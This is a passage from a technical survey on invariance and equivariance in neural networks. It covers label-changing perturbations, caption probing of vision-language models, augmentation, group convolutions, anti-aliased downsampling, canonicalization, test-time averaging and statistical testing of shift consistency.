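*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same idea for any input, using an oracle *o*, an ideal function that gives each input *x* its correct label *o(x)*. The paper calls a change to *x* a nuisance if the correct label stays the same and semantic if the label changes. Engineers should ask for invariance only to nuisance changes.

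The same transformation can change the correct label for one input but not for another. Mirroring a photograph of a cat still gives a cat, but mirroring a "turn left" sign gives a "turn right" sign. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9 but leaves a 0 unchanged. For digits, limiting rotation to perhaps 30° either way is safer than allowing a full turn, and is enough to cover sloping handwriting.

The choice of transformations also depends on the task. Editing "a red car" to "a blue car" doesn't change the correct output of a program that counts how many captions mention cars, but it does for a program that matches captions to photographs, because the caption no longer describes its photograph.

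Equivariance is the right requirement when the correct output changes in a way engineers can calculate. For example, they can require the network to swap the labels "turn left" and "turn right" when the image is mirrored, rather than exclude mirrored turn signs. Likewise, a 1° turn of the camera should move a bounding box near the centre by 17.5 pixels.

The whole system can still be wrong even if the box is equivariant. If a bracket has slipped by 1° and the software doesn't correct for the slip, it will place a cyclist 50 metres ahead about 87 cm too far to one side. The system needs another way to detect the slip, such as comparing the road markings with a map.

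The safe range for noise depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives *x* a different correct label. A network that tolerates changes larger than ε\*(x) around *x* must mislabel at least one altered image. A smaller tolerance avoids this, but it may exclude harmless changes that count as large by this measure, such as a slight shift.

A better measure of distance would remove the conflict if it always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify every new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest example. So engineers can't expect to find a general formula for the range.

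### Networks that ignore too much

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance with a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

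This network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to that of ordinary networks of the time. A search for similar images also succeeded on ResNet-152, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for separating the classes in the training data. A few useful clues may be enough for that, so the objective doesn't require the network to use the others.

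The lack of a limit on the size of the changes weakens this evidence. Tramèr and colleagues note that, without a limit, any misclassified photograph would count as an example of excessive invariance, since someone could "change" a correctly classified photograph into it. They therefore limited the size of the changes. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that classifiers trained to tolerate bounded noise were more vulnerable to such label-changing edits than ordinary classifiers.

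Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter images of handwritten digits. For each image, the program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed each pixel of the original by at most 0.4 to make it more like that image. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The program's edits changed the label people gave in 37 per cent of cases, and the hand edits did so in 88 per cent.

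They then tested a network proven to label 87 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 of the program's edits, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the edits made by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

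A tolerance of 0.4 is very large, and digits are much simpler than road scenes. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no network for more complex images tolerated comparable noise. But even networks trained with tolerances below 0.1 agreed with people on these edits less often than an ordinary network did. Adding rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement, but not to the ordinary network's level.

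More recent work searches for the changes a network has learned to be invariant to, without choosing a transformation in advance. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied single output units of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup". Their method starts with a reference image that strongly activates the unit. An evolutionary search then adjusts the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator, to find images that differ as much as possible from the reference while keeping the unit's activation close to its original level.

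They ran the search ten times for each of 77 units in a version of ResNet-50 trained to tolerate noise. The resulting images were an average Euclidean distance of 271 from the references. This is more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and the greatest possible distance for images of this size is about 388. The units' activation fell by 34 per cent on average. Extreme rotations, shifts and changes of scale produced images closer to the references but reduced the activation more, so tests limited to those transformations would have missed much of what the units ignore.

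The search can also maximise the difference in a later layer. Maximising pixel differences mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising differences in the middle layers changed texture and colour. In deep layers, the search changed the viewpoint or added more objects.

Some of these invariances are desirable, since a cup is still a cup from another angle. Tausani and colleagues showed 25 people such images for a twentieth of a second each and asked them to identify each one from 12 choices. They recognised images from the noise-tolerant network more often than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the search used deeper layers. The method does not show how often such images occur in use, and a 34 per cent fall in activation is not strict invariance.

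*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. It found graphs with different structures that produced the same internal activations. Changing the networks' design and training reduced the problem.

### Rewording a caption and changing its meaning

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested both invariance and sensitivity in nine models that score how well a caption matches a picture. Lee used 40,000 photographs with five captions each, and reworded the captions by, for example, adding "a photo of" or switching to the passive voice. Lee also made false captions by replacing one word for an object, a colour or a number. This gave about 1.2 million comparisons with reworded captions and 80,632 with false ones.

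The invariance error is the average change in the score after rewording. For the false captions, Lee measured the average fall in the score and how often the original caption scored higher. By chance, the original would score higher about 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | Invariance error | Average fall for a false caption | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
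| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base (224 pixels) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |

The large SigLIP model's invariance error is close to OpenCLIP's, so testing only rewording would make the two look similar. But SigLIP hardly distinguished true captions from false ones. A false word lowered its score about a sixth as much as rewording changed it, whereas for OpenCLIP a false word had five times the effect of rewording.

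CLIP scored the original caption above the edited one in 95.5 per cent of cases when the edited caption had the wrong object, 82.7 per cent when it had the wrong colour and 66.5 per cent when it had the wrong number. When Lee reworded captions before making them false, the overall rate fell from 86.6 to 74.7 per cent.

Lee suggests that SigLIP did badly because its training scores each pair of picture and caption separately, while CLIP's training compares several captions for the same picture, but the study did not retrain the models to check this. SigLIP names objects well in standard tests, so its near-chance result on captions that name the wrong object is surprising and needs to be replicated. The automatic edits may also leave some captions true, for instance if "dog" becomes "cat" in a caption for a photograph that shows both.

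### Pairing each invariance test with a sensitivity test

The results for digits and captions suggest that engineers who test whether a network ignores a harmless change should also test whether it responds to a similar change that alters the correct answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) shows why the two changes need to be similar.

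Dong and Qin trained networks to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a graph. Attaching another graph through a single link never affects which of the original links belong to the tree, because the new link isn't part of any loop. Attaching it through two links creates a loop, and one of the original links may then drop out of the tree. They could therefore calculate the correct answer for every change without human judgement.

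In one experiment, a network was trained by several methods to ignore graphs attached through one link. Its output wrongly changed in 2.91 per cent of cases before the training and in 0.52 to 2.02 per cent afterwards, depending on the method. Its accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly changed. But the network also began to ignore more of the two-link attachments that changed the correct answer. It responded to 97.6 per cent of them before the training and to only 66.0 to 79.0 per cent afterwards.

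A different sensitivity test missed this loss. When Dong and Qin changed the answer by lowering the weight of a link in the original graph, the network still responded about 99.5 per cent of the time. It had learned to ignore only attached material, so only a test with attached material revealed the problem.

This loss was avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin ran the network trained without invariance separately on each part of the graph that stays connected when any one point is removed. This eliminated the wrong changes and kept the response to two-link attachments at 98.1 per cent. The experiment used small artificial graphs, and the links connecting the two-link attachments also had lower weights, so the size of the loss may differ on other tasks.

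For an emergency brake, engineers could pair a test that shifts a cyclist across the picture with one that removes the cyclist from the same picture. They could also pair a test that rotates a turn sign by a few degrees with one that mirrors it. If they train the network to ignore artificial fog, they should also test it with fog thick enough to hide the cyclist. The network should not report a clear road with high confidence in that case.

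## Training and designing networks to be invariant

Ordinary training rarely makes a network fully invariant to a transformation. To make it more invariant, engineers can train it on transformed examples, build invariance into its layers, convert each input to a standard view before the network processes it, or average its outputs over several transformed copies of the input. Training on transformed examples doesn't guarantee invariance, and the other methods can guarantee it only for certain transformations.

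### Training on transformed examples

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples to the training set, with the same labels. For example, engineers can shift each photograph by a few random pixels. The method works with any network and any change that software can produce, including artificial fog and reworded sentences. Training takes longer, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained without augmentation.

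Augmentation encourages invariance by penalising variation. Suppose the correct output is *y* for every transformed version *Tx* of an input, and let f̄(x) be the network's average output over those versions. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average over T of |f(Tx) − y|² = |f̄(x) − y|² + average over T of |f(Tx) − f̄(x)|²

The last term is zero only if all versions get the same output. But training reduces the sum of the two terms, so some variation can remain if removing it would make the average output less accurate. The formula also covers only the training examples, and outputs for new inputs may vary more.

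Duan and Montúfar proved that this trade-off disappears in deep linear networks trained with squared error. Such a network in effect multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. Any part of *W* that responds to differences between versions of an input adds to the error without changing the average output, so the best *W* has no such part. It is the same matrix that engineers would find by hard-wiring invariance, which means allowing only invariant matrices from the start.

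One experiment compared data augmentation with hard-wired invariance on 1,000 handwritten digits of 14 by 14 pixels, leaving out the 9s and asking for invariance to quarter turns. Both methods reached similar accuracy after about 500 passes through the data, but augmentation needed four times as many examples and about four times as many weights. The hard-wired network could start by reducing the 196 pixels to 49 values that stay the same under quarter turns.

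The equivalence may fail in ordinary networks, which are non-linear and are usually trained with a different measure of error. Duan and Montúfar mention earlier experiments in which shallow ReLU networks did not learn genuine invariance from data, although other experiments suggest that non-linear networks can learn it with enough examples.

Augmentation can also help a network retain information about position. *SEIS* (2026) scored the internal layers of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, for equivariance. The deeper layers scored about 0.62 after training with affine changes and about 0.45 without them.

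### Does learned invariance carry over to other categories?

A network can label transformed images correctly without being invariant, for example by using some of its internal units for upright faces and others for rotated ones. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, trained classifiers on photographs of 388 people and on ImageNet, but transformed the training images of only some categories. They then tested the classifiers on transformed images of the other categories. A network that was invariant to the transformation across all categories would do well on these too.

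The results depended on the transformation. For colour changes, transforming a few categories in training was enough for high accuracy on the rest. For blur, accuracy on the rest grew substantially as training included more blurred categories. For rotations by 90 or 180 degrees, accuracy on the rest rose by only a few percentage points, even with the largest number of rotated categories.

When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, accuracy on those categories was close to 100 per cent. The network had learned to use the transformation as a clue. If only a few people's photographs are blurred, blur is evidence that a picture shows one of them, and the network mostly mistook transformed images of other people for these few. Engineers who add artificial fog only to pictures of cars could likewise train a network to classify foggy pictures as cars. The networks were fairly small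 and the rotations large, so newer networks may do better with slight tilts. But high accuracy on the augmented categories is not enough to show that a network is invariant.

### Worst-case training and consistency losses

Random transformed copies help most with average consistency. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, cite an experiment in which augmentation made classifiers more robust to shifts and rotations on average but left some transformations that still fooled them. Worst-case training addresses this by minimising

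average over x of max over T of loss(f(Tx), y)

where the loss is a measure of error. In practice, software tries several transformations of each training example and trains on the one with the largest loss. With ten candidates, this takes about ten extra runs of the network per example. The search can miss the most damaging transformation, so worst-case training proves nothing either. If the allowed range is too wide, it also teaches the network to ignore changes that matter, as happened with the noise-tolerant digit classifiers in the previous section.

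A consistency loss penalises the network for giving different outputs to two versions of an input. It doesn't need the correct label, so engineers can use it on unlabelled data. Used alone, however, it can produce a network that always gives the same answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model that answers questions about medical images, using only a penalty for answering rephrased questions differently. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

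They solved this by adding a term for accuracy:

L = ½ [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)] + λ × (error on the correct answer)

Here *p* and *q* are the model's probabilities for the original question and the rephrased one, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger λ gives more weight to accuracy. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes several related methods for language models. One trains the model on each request together with a version altered by synonyms, paraphrasing or similar-sounding words, and penalises errors on both.

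### Group convolutions

Hard-wiring makes a network invariant regardless of the examples it trains on. Many image networks contain layers called convolutions, which have a similar property called equivariance. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the image shifts, the sums shift with it, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. Averaging the sums over all positions then gives a number that is invariant to shifts.

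This doesn't work for rotation, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges will not respond to the same edges once they are vertical. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved the problem for quarter turns by applying each filter in four orientations. Let *g* be any combination of a shift and a quarter turn, *x*(*p*) the brightness of pixel *p*, and ψ the filter. Their first layer computes

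F(g) = sum over p of x(p) ψ(g⁻¹p)

Now transform the image by *u*, so that pixel *p* has the brightness x(u⁻¹p). Replacing *p* by *up* in the sum gives

sum over p of x(p) ψ(g⁻¹up) = F(u⁻¹g)

The layer therefore produces the same numbers as before, in different places. Later layers use filters that also extend over the four orientations, and the same argument applies to them. Averaging over all positions and orientations at the end makes the output invariant.

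This guarantee holds for any weights, even before training, apart from effects at the edges of the image. In 2016, the network gave the best result on a standard set of rotated digits, with an error rate of 2.28 per cent. But the guarantee covers only quarter turns and, in a larger version with eight orientations, mirror images. Other rotations don't map the grid of pixels onto itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover a camera that tilts by 5 degrees.

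*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) notes that these filters have four or eight times as many weights as ordinary ones. For quarter turns, engineers can cancel the increase by halving the number of channels (separate feature maps) in each layer. Each remaining channel is still computed in four orientations, so the layer has twice as many input and output maps as an ordinary layer and does four times as many multiplications.

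Building symmetry into a network doesn't always work better than data augmentation. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared the two on predicting molecular properties, using the same basic network. With built-in symmetry, the error fell faster as the training set grew, but augmentation sometimes gave better results with little data. This contradicts the common assumption that exact symmetry helps most when examples are scarce.

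### Why downsampling breaks shift invariance

Most convolutional networks are not invariant even to shifts, because they downsample their feature maps to save memory and computation. Downsampling usually means keeping every second value in each direction.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* gives a small example with a row of eight numbers. The layer takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours:

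- 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1.
- The same row shifted by one place, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

The striped pattern has turned into a uniform one. This is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the remaining samples shows up as a different, coarser pattern. Aliasing also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

The standard remedy is to blur before discarding values. In the example, this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two are now closer, and both average 0.75. Blurring raised the consistency of ResNet-50 by up to 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers instead raised consistency by only 0.6 points.

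Blurring doesn't make the network fully invariant, because non-linear functions follow it. For example, a ReLU layer can subtract 0.75 and replace negative results with zero. The original row then becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25, which averages 0.125, while the shifted row becomes all zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić showed that even an ideal blur leaves this problem.

### Adaptive sampling and alias-free layers

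In two dimensions, keeping every second value in each direction allows four possible grids. Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps the grid whose values have the largest Euclidean norm.

Taking the larger value of every pair of neighbours in the row of eight numbers, including overlapping pairs, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. One grid contains 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift by one place swaps the grids, but the method keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 in both cases. Later layers therefore receive the same values, except perhaps for a shift, so ReLU no longer causes any difference.

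The method needs no extra weights and gives 100 per cent consistency even in an untrained network. This guarantee holds only when images shift by whole pixels and wrap around at the edges, and the convolutions wrap around too. If new pixels enter at the edge instead, each layer can spread the difference further across the image. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with one learned in training. In published results on ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 69.1 per cent accuracy with the learned rule and 67.6 per cent with the fixed one, both with full consistency.

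Vision transformers have a similar problem. They divide an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. They then repeatedly update each list using the others, a step called attention. Shifting the image by one pixel moves parts of it across the borders between patches, which changes every list.

*Alias-Free ViT* changes several parts of such a network. It removes fine detail before each step that shrinks the image. Non-linear functions can create new fine detail, so it enlarges the feature maps before applying these functions and filters the result. It replaces ordinary attention with a version that compares channels instead of patches. For each pair of channels, this version multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift only reorders the products, so their sum stays the same.

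The table compares the original network, XCiT-Small, with two modified versions on ImageNet. All the shifts wrap around.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Correct under every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
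| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

A half-pixel shift creates new values between the old ones instead of swapping the grids, so the guarantee for adaptive sampling no longer holds. The alias-free version handles both kinds of shift well, but its consistency is just under 100 per cent because the filtering around its non-linear functions is imperfect. Polynomial functions would make the consistency exact, but they reduced accuracy considerably. The alias-free version also took seven times as long to train as the original, mainly because the filtering runs slowly on current graphics processors. It did better than the other networks in tests where new pixels entered at the edge, although there is no guarantee for that case.

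Engineers can also make a trained transformer depend less on position. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2 and DINOv3, two networks that turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. On microscope images with no preferred direction, a linear formula could predict a patch's position from its list, with an R² of 0.86 for DINOv2 and 0.97 for DINOv3 (1 means perfect prediction). They replaced the networks' position codes with a rule based only on the distance between patches, and retrained each network to reproduce its original outputs. R² then fell below zero, which means the formula did worse than guessing the average position. But a 1,500 by 1,500 pixel image now needed 765 megabytes of memory instead of 240, and the DINOv2 version handled large objects less well.

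### Choosing a standard view

Canonicalization makes a system invariant by changing the network's input instead of the network. A program *c* converts every version *Tx* of an image *x* into the same standard view, so c(Tx) = c(x). Then f(c(Tx)) = f(c(x)) for any network *f*.

Shifman and Weiss used this idea to handle small camera shifts that do not wrap around. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works as follows:

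1. Take every crop of *k* by *k* pixels from an image of *n* by *n* pixels.
2. Score each crop with a fixed formula that uses only the pixels inside it.
3. Keep only the crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
4. Run the network on the highest-scoring crop that remains.

When the camera shifts by one pixel, most of the old crops still appear in the new image. If the formula selects the same crop, the network receives exactly the same input and gives the same output. The formula doesn't have to find the main object. One version scores each crop by multiplying each pixel by a fixed random number, adding the results and taking the remainder after division by a constant.

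Their theorem assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. Each image has *m* = *n* − *k* + 1 crop positions in each direction. Together, the image and all its versions shifted by up to Δ pixels contain (m + 2Δ)² different crops, and (m − 2Δ)² of these appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop of all is one of the shared ones, every version selects it. This gives

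worst-case consistency ≥ ((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))²

With *n* = 224 and *k* = 140, *m* is 85. The bound is (83/87)², or 91.0 per cent, for shifts of one pixel, but 42.3 per cent for shifts of up to nine pixels. The bound describes the average over many images and doesn't certify any particular one. Real scoring formulas may also favour some positions over others.

Shifman and Weiss tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives worst-case consistency for the label and for the nearest neighbour (the most similar photograph). The "Mexican hat" formula favours crops whose centre contrasts with its surroundings.

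| Method | Accuracy | Same neighbour, 1 pixel | Same neighbour, 9 pixels | Same label, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 84.1% | 62.4% | 26.9% | 93.5% |
| With random formula | 82.7% | 94.7% | 61.5% | 98.7% |
| With "Mexican hat" formula | 82.4% | 95.1% | 63.1% | 98.8% |

For one-pixel shifts, this greatly improves consistency and lowers accuracy by less than two points, with no retraining and only one run of the network. Accuracy falls because the network receives only about 39 per cent of the picture's area. Smaller crops would raise consistency further but lower accuracy. If the crops may wrap around the edges, the method gives 100 per cent consistency under wrap-around shifts, with an accuracy of 83.9 per cent. It doesn't cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

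Other programs choose among rotations or changes in lighting. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained networks to score many versions of an image and keeps the best one. This method guarantees invariance only to changes that can be undone, which excludes many changes of viewpoint. According to the paper, the chosen version may also look unlike the images the classifier trained on, which lowers accuracy. These programs can even reduce accuracy on images that were already upright, by transforming them unnecessarily, according to *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026).

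*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that a small change to the input may abruptly switch the selected view. If two crops have almost equal scores, faint noise could change which one scores higher, and the network would then receive a different part of the picture. Selecting a view this way can therefore make a system more invariant to shifts but, for some images, less resilient to noise.

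### Averaging over transformed copies

The remaining method runs the network on several transformed copies of an input and averages the outputs. If there is one copy for each transformation in a group, the average is exactly invariant, because transforming the input only changes the order in which the same outputs are added. But averaging over all wrap-around shifts of a 224 by 224 pixel image would take 50,176 runs. A continuous group has infinitely many members, and *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes exact averaging over such groups as often intractable. Engineers therefore usually average over a sample, which makes the output less variable but not strictly invariant.

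Averaging can also make the output more accurate. Suppose each of *n* outputs has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

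With *n* = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5625σ². Eight independent errors would give 0.125σ², so correlation removes much of the benefit. The variance never falls below ρσ², or half the original in this example, however many copies engineers use. An error that all the copies share, such as a constant bias, doesn't shrink at all.

*Invariant Transformation and Resampling based Epistemic-Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, 2026) applied this to a radio receiver with several antennas. The receiver must recover the transmitted symbols *s* from a signal y = Hs + noise, where *H* describes how the symbols mix during transmission. Reversing the signs of both *y* and *H* leaves *s* unchanged, so an ideal receiver would give the same answer for both versions. A trained network made somewhat different errors on the two versions. The errors had a variance of 0.385 on each version and a correlation of 0.71.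 The formula predicts a variance of 0.33 for the average of the two outputs, which is what Hu measured. Averaging reduced the share of wrong symbols from 5.7 to 5.1 per cent.

Hu describes this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to imperfect learning. Averaging reduces the error that depends on which version of the input the network receives. It helps less when the signal is noisy, because the noise affects all versions and makes their errors more alike. Even with unlimited versions, a correlation of 0.71 between their errors would leave a variance of about 0.27.

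Unlike Hu's transformations, common image edits may change the problem statistically. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) examined averaging a network's predictions over altered copies of small medical images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. This method relies on the assumption that the average prediction for the copies is close to the prediction for the original. This assumption failed systematically, and averaging could make the classifications worse.

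Averaging over transformed copies of an input can close the accuracy gap between a network trained with augmentation and an invariant one. In an experiment with rotated inputs, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a network trained with augmentation never reached an accuracy target that an invariant network reached. When both networks averaged over the same rotated copies when making predictions, the augmented network matched the invariant one. The invariant network in this experiment got its invariance from averaging, so the result may not extend to group convolutions, which build symmetry into every layer.

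The main drawback of averaging is that the network must run on every copy of the input. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, so averaging over eight copies leaves about 4 milliseconds for each copy unless they run in parallel. Engineers can save time by using only copies that vary in ways known to cause instability. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, averages only over different positions of the patch grid.

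For language models, *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) averaged over paraphrases of each question and gained one to two percentage points in accuracy on six sets of questions. The results also varied less, except on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which the model's accuracy was about 3 per cent. There, paraphrasing increased the standard deviation from 17.1 to 19.0 per cent, probably because it added variation without helping the model find the answers.

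## Testing whether invariance holds in practice

When a network's design doesn't guarantee invariance to a change in its input, engineers have to apply that change to some inputs and count how often the output differs. Researchers have done this for image classifiers, models that answer questions about pictures, and language models that carry out tasks.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testing usually requires a way to tell whether each output is correct. For a photograph, this may mean paying someone to label it. For a request such as "summarise this letter", there is no single correct answer to compare with. Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by comparing outputs with each other. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide it into four steps:

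1. Choose a source input, such as a photograph from a car's camera.
2. Transform it to make a follow-up input, for example by shifting the photograph by one pixel.
3. Run the network on both inputs.
4. Check whether the two outputs have the required relation.

When an image is shifted by one pixel, the label must stay the same and the bounding box must move by one pixel. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a program judges the sentiment of "The movie is good", and the tester changes "good" to "excellent". If the program's label changes from positive to neutral, the tester knows, without labelling either sentence, that the program got at least one of them wrong.

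These tests don't need labelled inputs, so a computer can run a very large number of them. But a network also passes if it makes the same mistake on both inputs, so engineers still need to measure accuracy on labelled examples.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester picks a photograph and a shift at random 3,000 times, and the label never changes. If the true change rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. The tester can find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it by setting this probability to 5 per cent:

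(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

If 3,000 trials produce no change, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the change rate is below 0.1 per cent, because a rate of 0.1 per cent or more would give that result less than 5 per cent of the time. In general, the limit after *n* trials without a change is roughly 3/*n*. If one trial does produce a change, the tester needs about 4,750 trials to establish the same 0.1 per cent limit.

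For a camera that records 30 frames per second, a rate of 0.1 per cent allows a changed label about every 33 seconds. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a change.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester shifts each of 100 photographs 30 times, there are 3,000 trials but still only 100 photographs, which may include no fragile ones. If no label changes, the tester can only say that fewer than about 3 per cent of photographs would fail such a series of shifts. The result also applies only to the kinds of photographs and shifts in the sample, so trials on sunny days don't limit the change rate in rain.

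Random trials can miss rare failures. Suppose each photograph has 10,000 allowed changes and exactly one of them alters the label. Then 3,000 random trials will find no altered label about 74 per cent of the time, even though worst-case consistency is zero. To measure worst-case consistency, the tester has to look for the most damaging change to each photograph.

A tester can try every whole-pixel shift of up to nine pixels in each direction, because there are only 360. There are far too many patterns of pixel noise to try them all, so testers search for one that changes the label. Software calculates how each pixel affects the winning score, changes all the pixels slightly to lower that score, and repeats this until the label changes or the noise reaches its size limit. Even if the search fails, a damaging change may still exist.

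### One-pixel shifts

Convolutional networks were long expected to ignore small shifts, both because of their design and because engineers trained them on randomly cropped photographs. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that they often don't. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four kinds of one-pixel change:

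- moving a crop of the photograph by one pixel diagonally
- shrinking the photograph, placing it on a black background and moving it by one pixel
- doing the same, but filling in the background with colours from the photograph
- enlarging the small photograph by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels

In the worst combinations of network and change, the network gave a different label to nearly 30 per cent of the photographs. Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every photograph rather than searching for a damaging one, so this figure measures how common the failures are rather than how severe they can get.

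The result depended a lot on the kind of change. One version of ResNet-50 changed its label for 29 per cent of photographs on a black background, but for only 14 per cent of cropped ones. Another version did so for 20 and 6 per cent. Photographs on a black background look unlike most of the training data, and Azulay and Weiss argue that data augmentation makes a network invariant only for patterns similar to those it trained on.

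They also trained simple classifiers on the output of individual layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 per cent of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, but more often for those trained on deeper layers. This fits the explanation that downsampling breaks invariance. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, downsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so it should be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 shifts.

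These networks are now old, but Shifman and Weiss tested newer ones in 2024, using realistic shifts, in which new pixels enter at the edge of the image. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 by 224, and then moved the crop by one or more pixels. The table shows the results for one-pixel shifts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. As before, the neighbour is the most similar photograph of the same class.

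| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

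DINOv2 gave the same label after 97.6 per cent of random shifts, but for 6.5 per cent of the photographs, at least one shift changed the label. With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error on the 6.5 per cent figure is about 1.5 percentage points.

Training on about two billion captioned pictures did not give OpenCLIP better worst-case label consistency than ResNet-50, although some researchers had expected very large training sets to solve the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenCLIP's labels came from the most similar stored examples and ResNet-50's from a trained classifier. Larger models may be somewhat more consistent. ConvNeXt-L gave the same label under every one-pixel shift for 94.4 per cent of photographs, compared with 89.8 per cent for the smaller ConvNeXt-T.

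AFC is a convolutional network designed to give exactly the same output after any wrap-around shift, so it would score 100 per cent for consistency in a test that used only such shifts. Its guarantee doesn't cover realistic shifts, which bring new pixels in at the edge, though it was still the most consistent network in the table. For 2.7 per cent of the photographs, at least one realistic one-pixel shift changed the label, and for 10.2 per cent, at least one changed the nearest neighbour. With shifts of up to nine pixels, these figures rose to 12.3 and 45.0 per cent.

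### Changes inside the network

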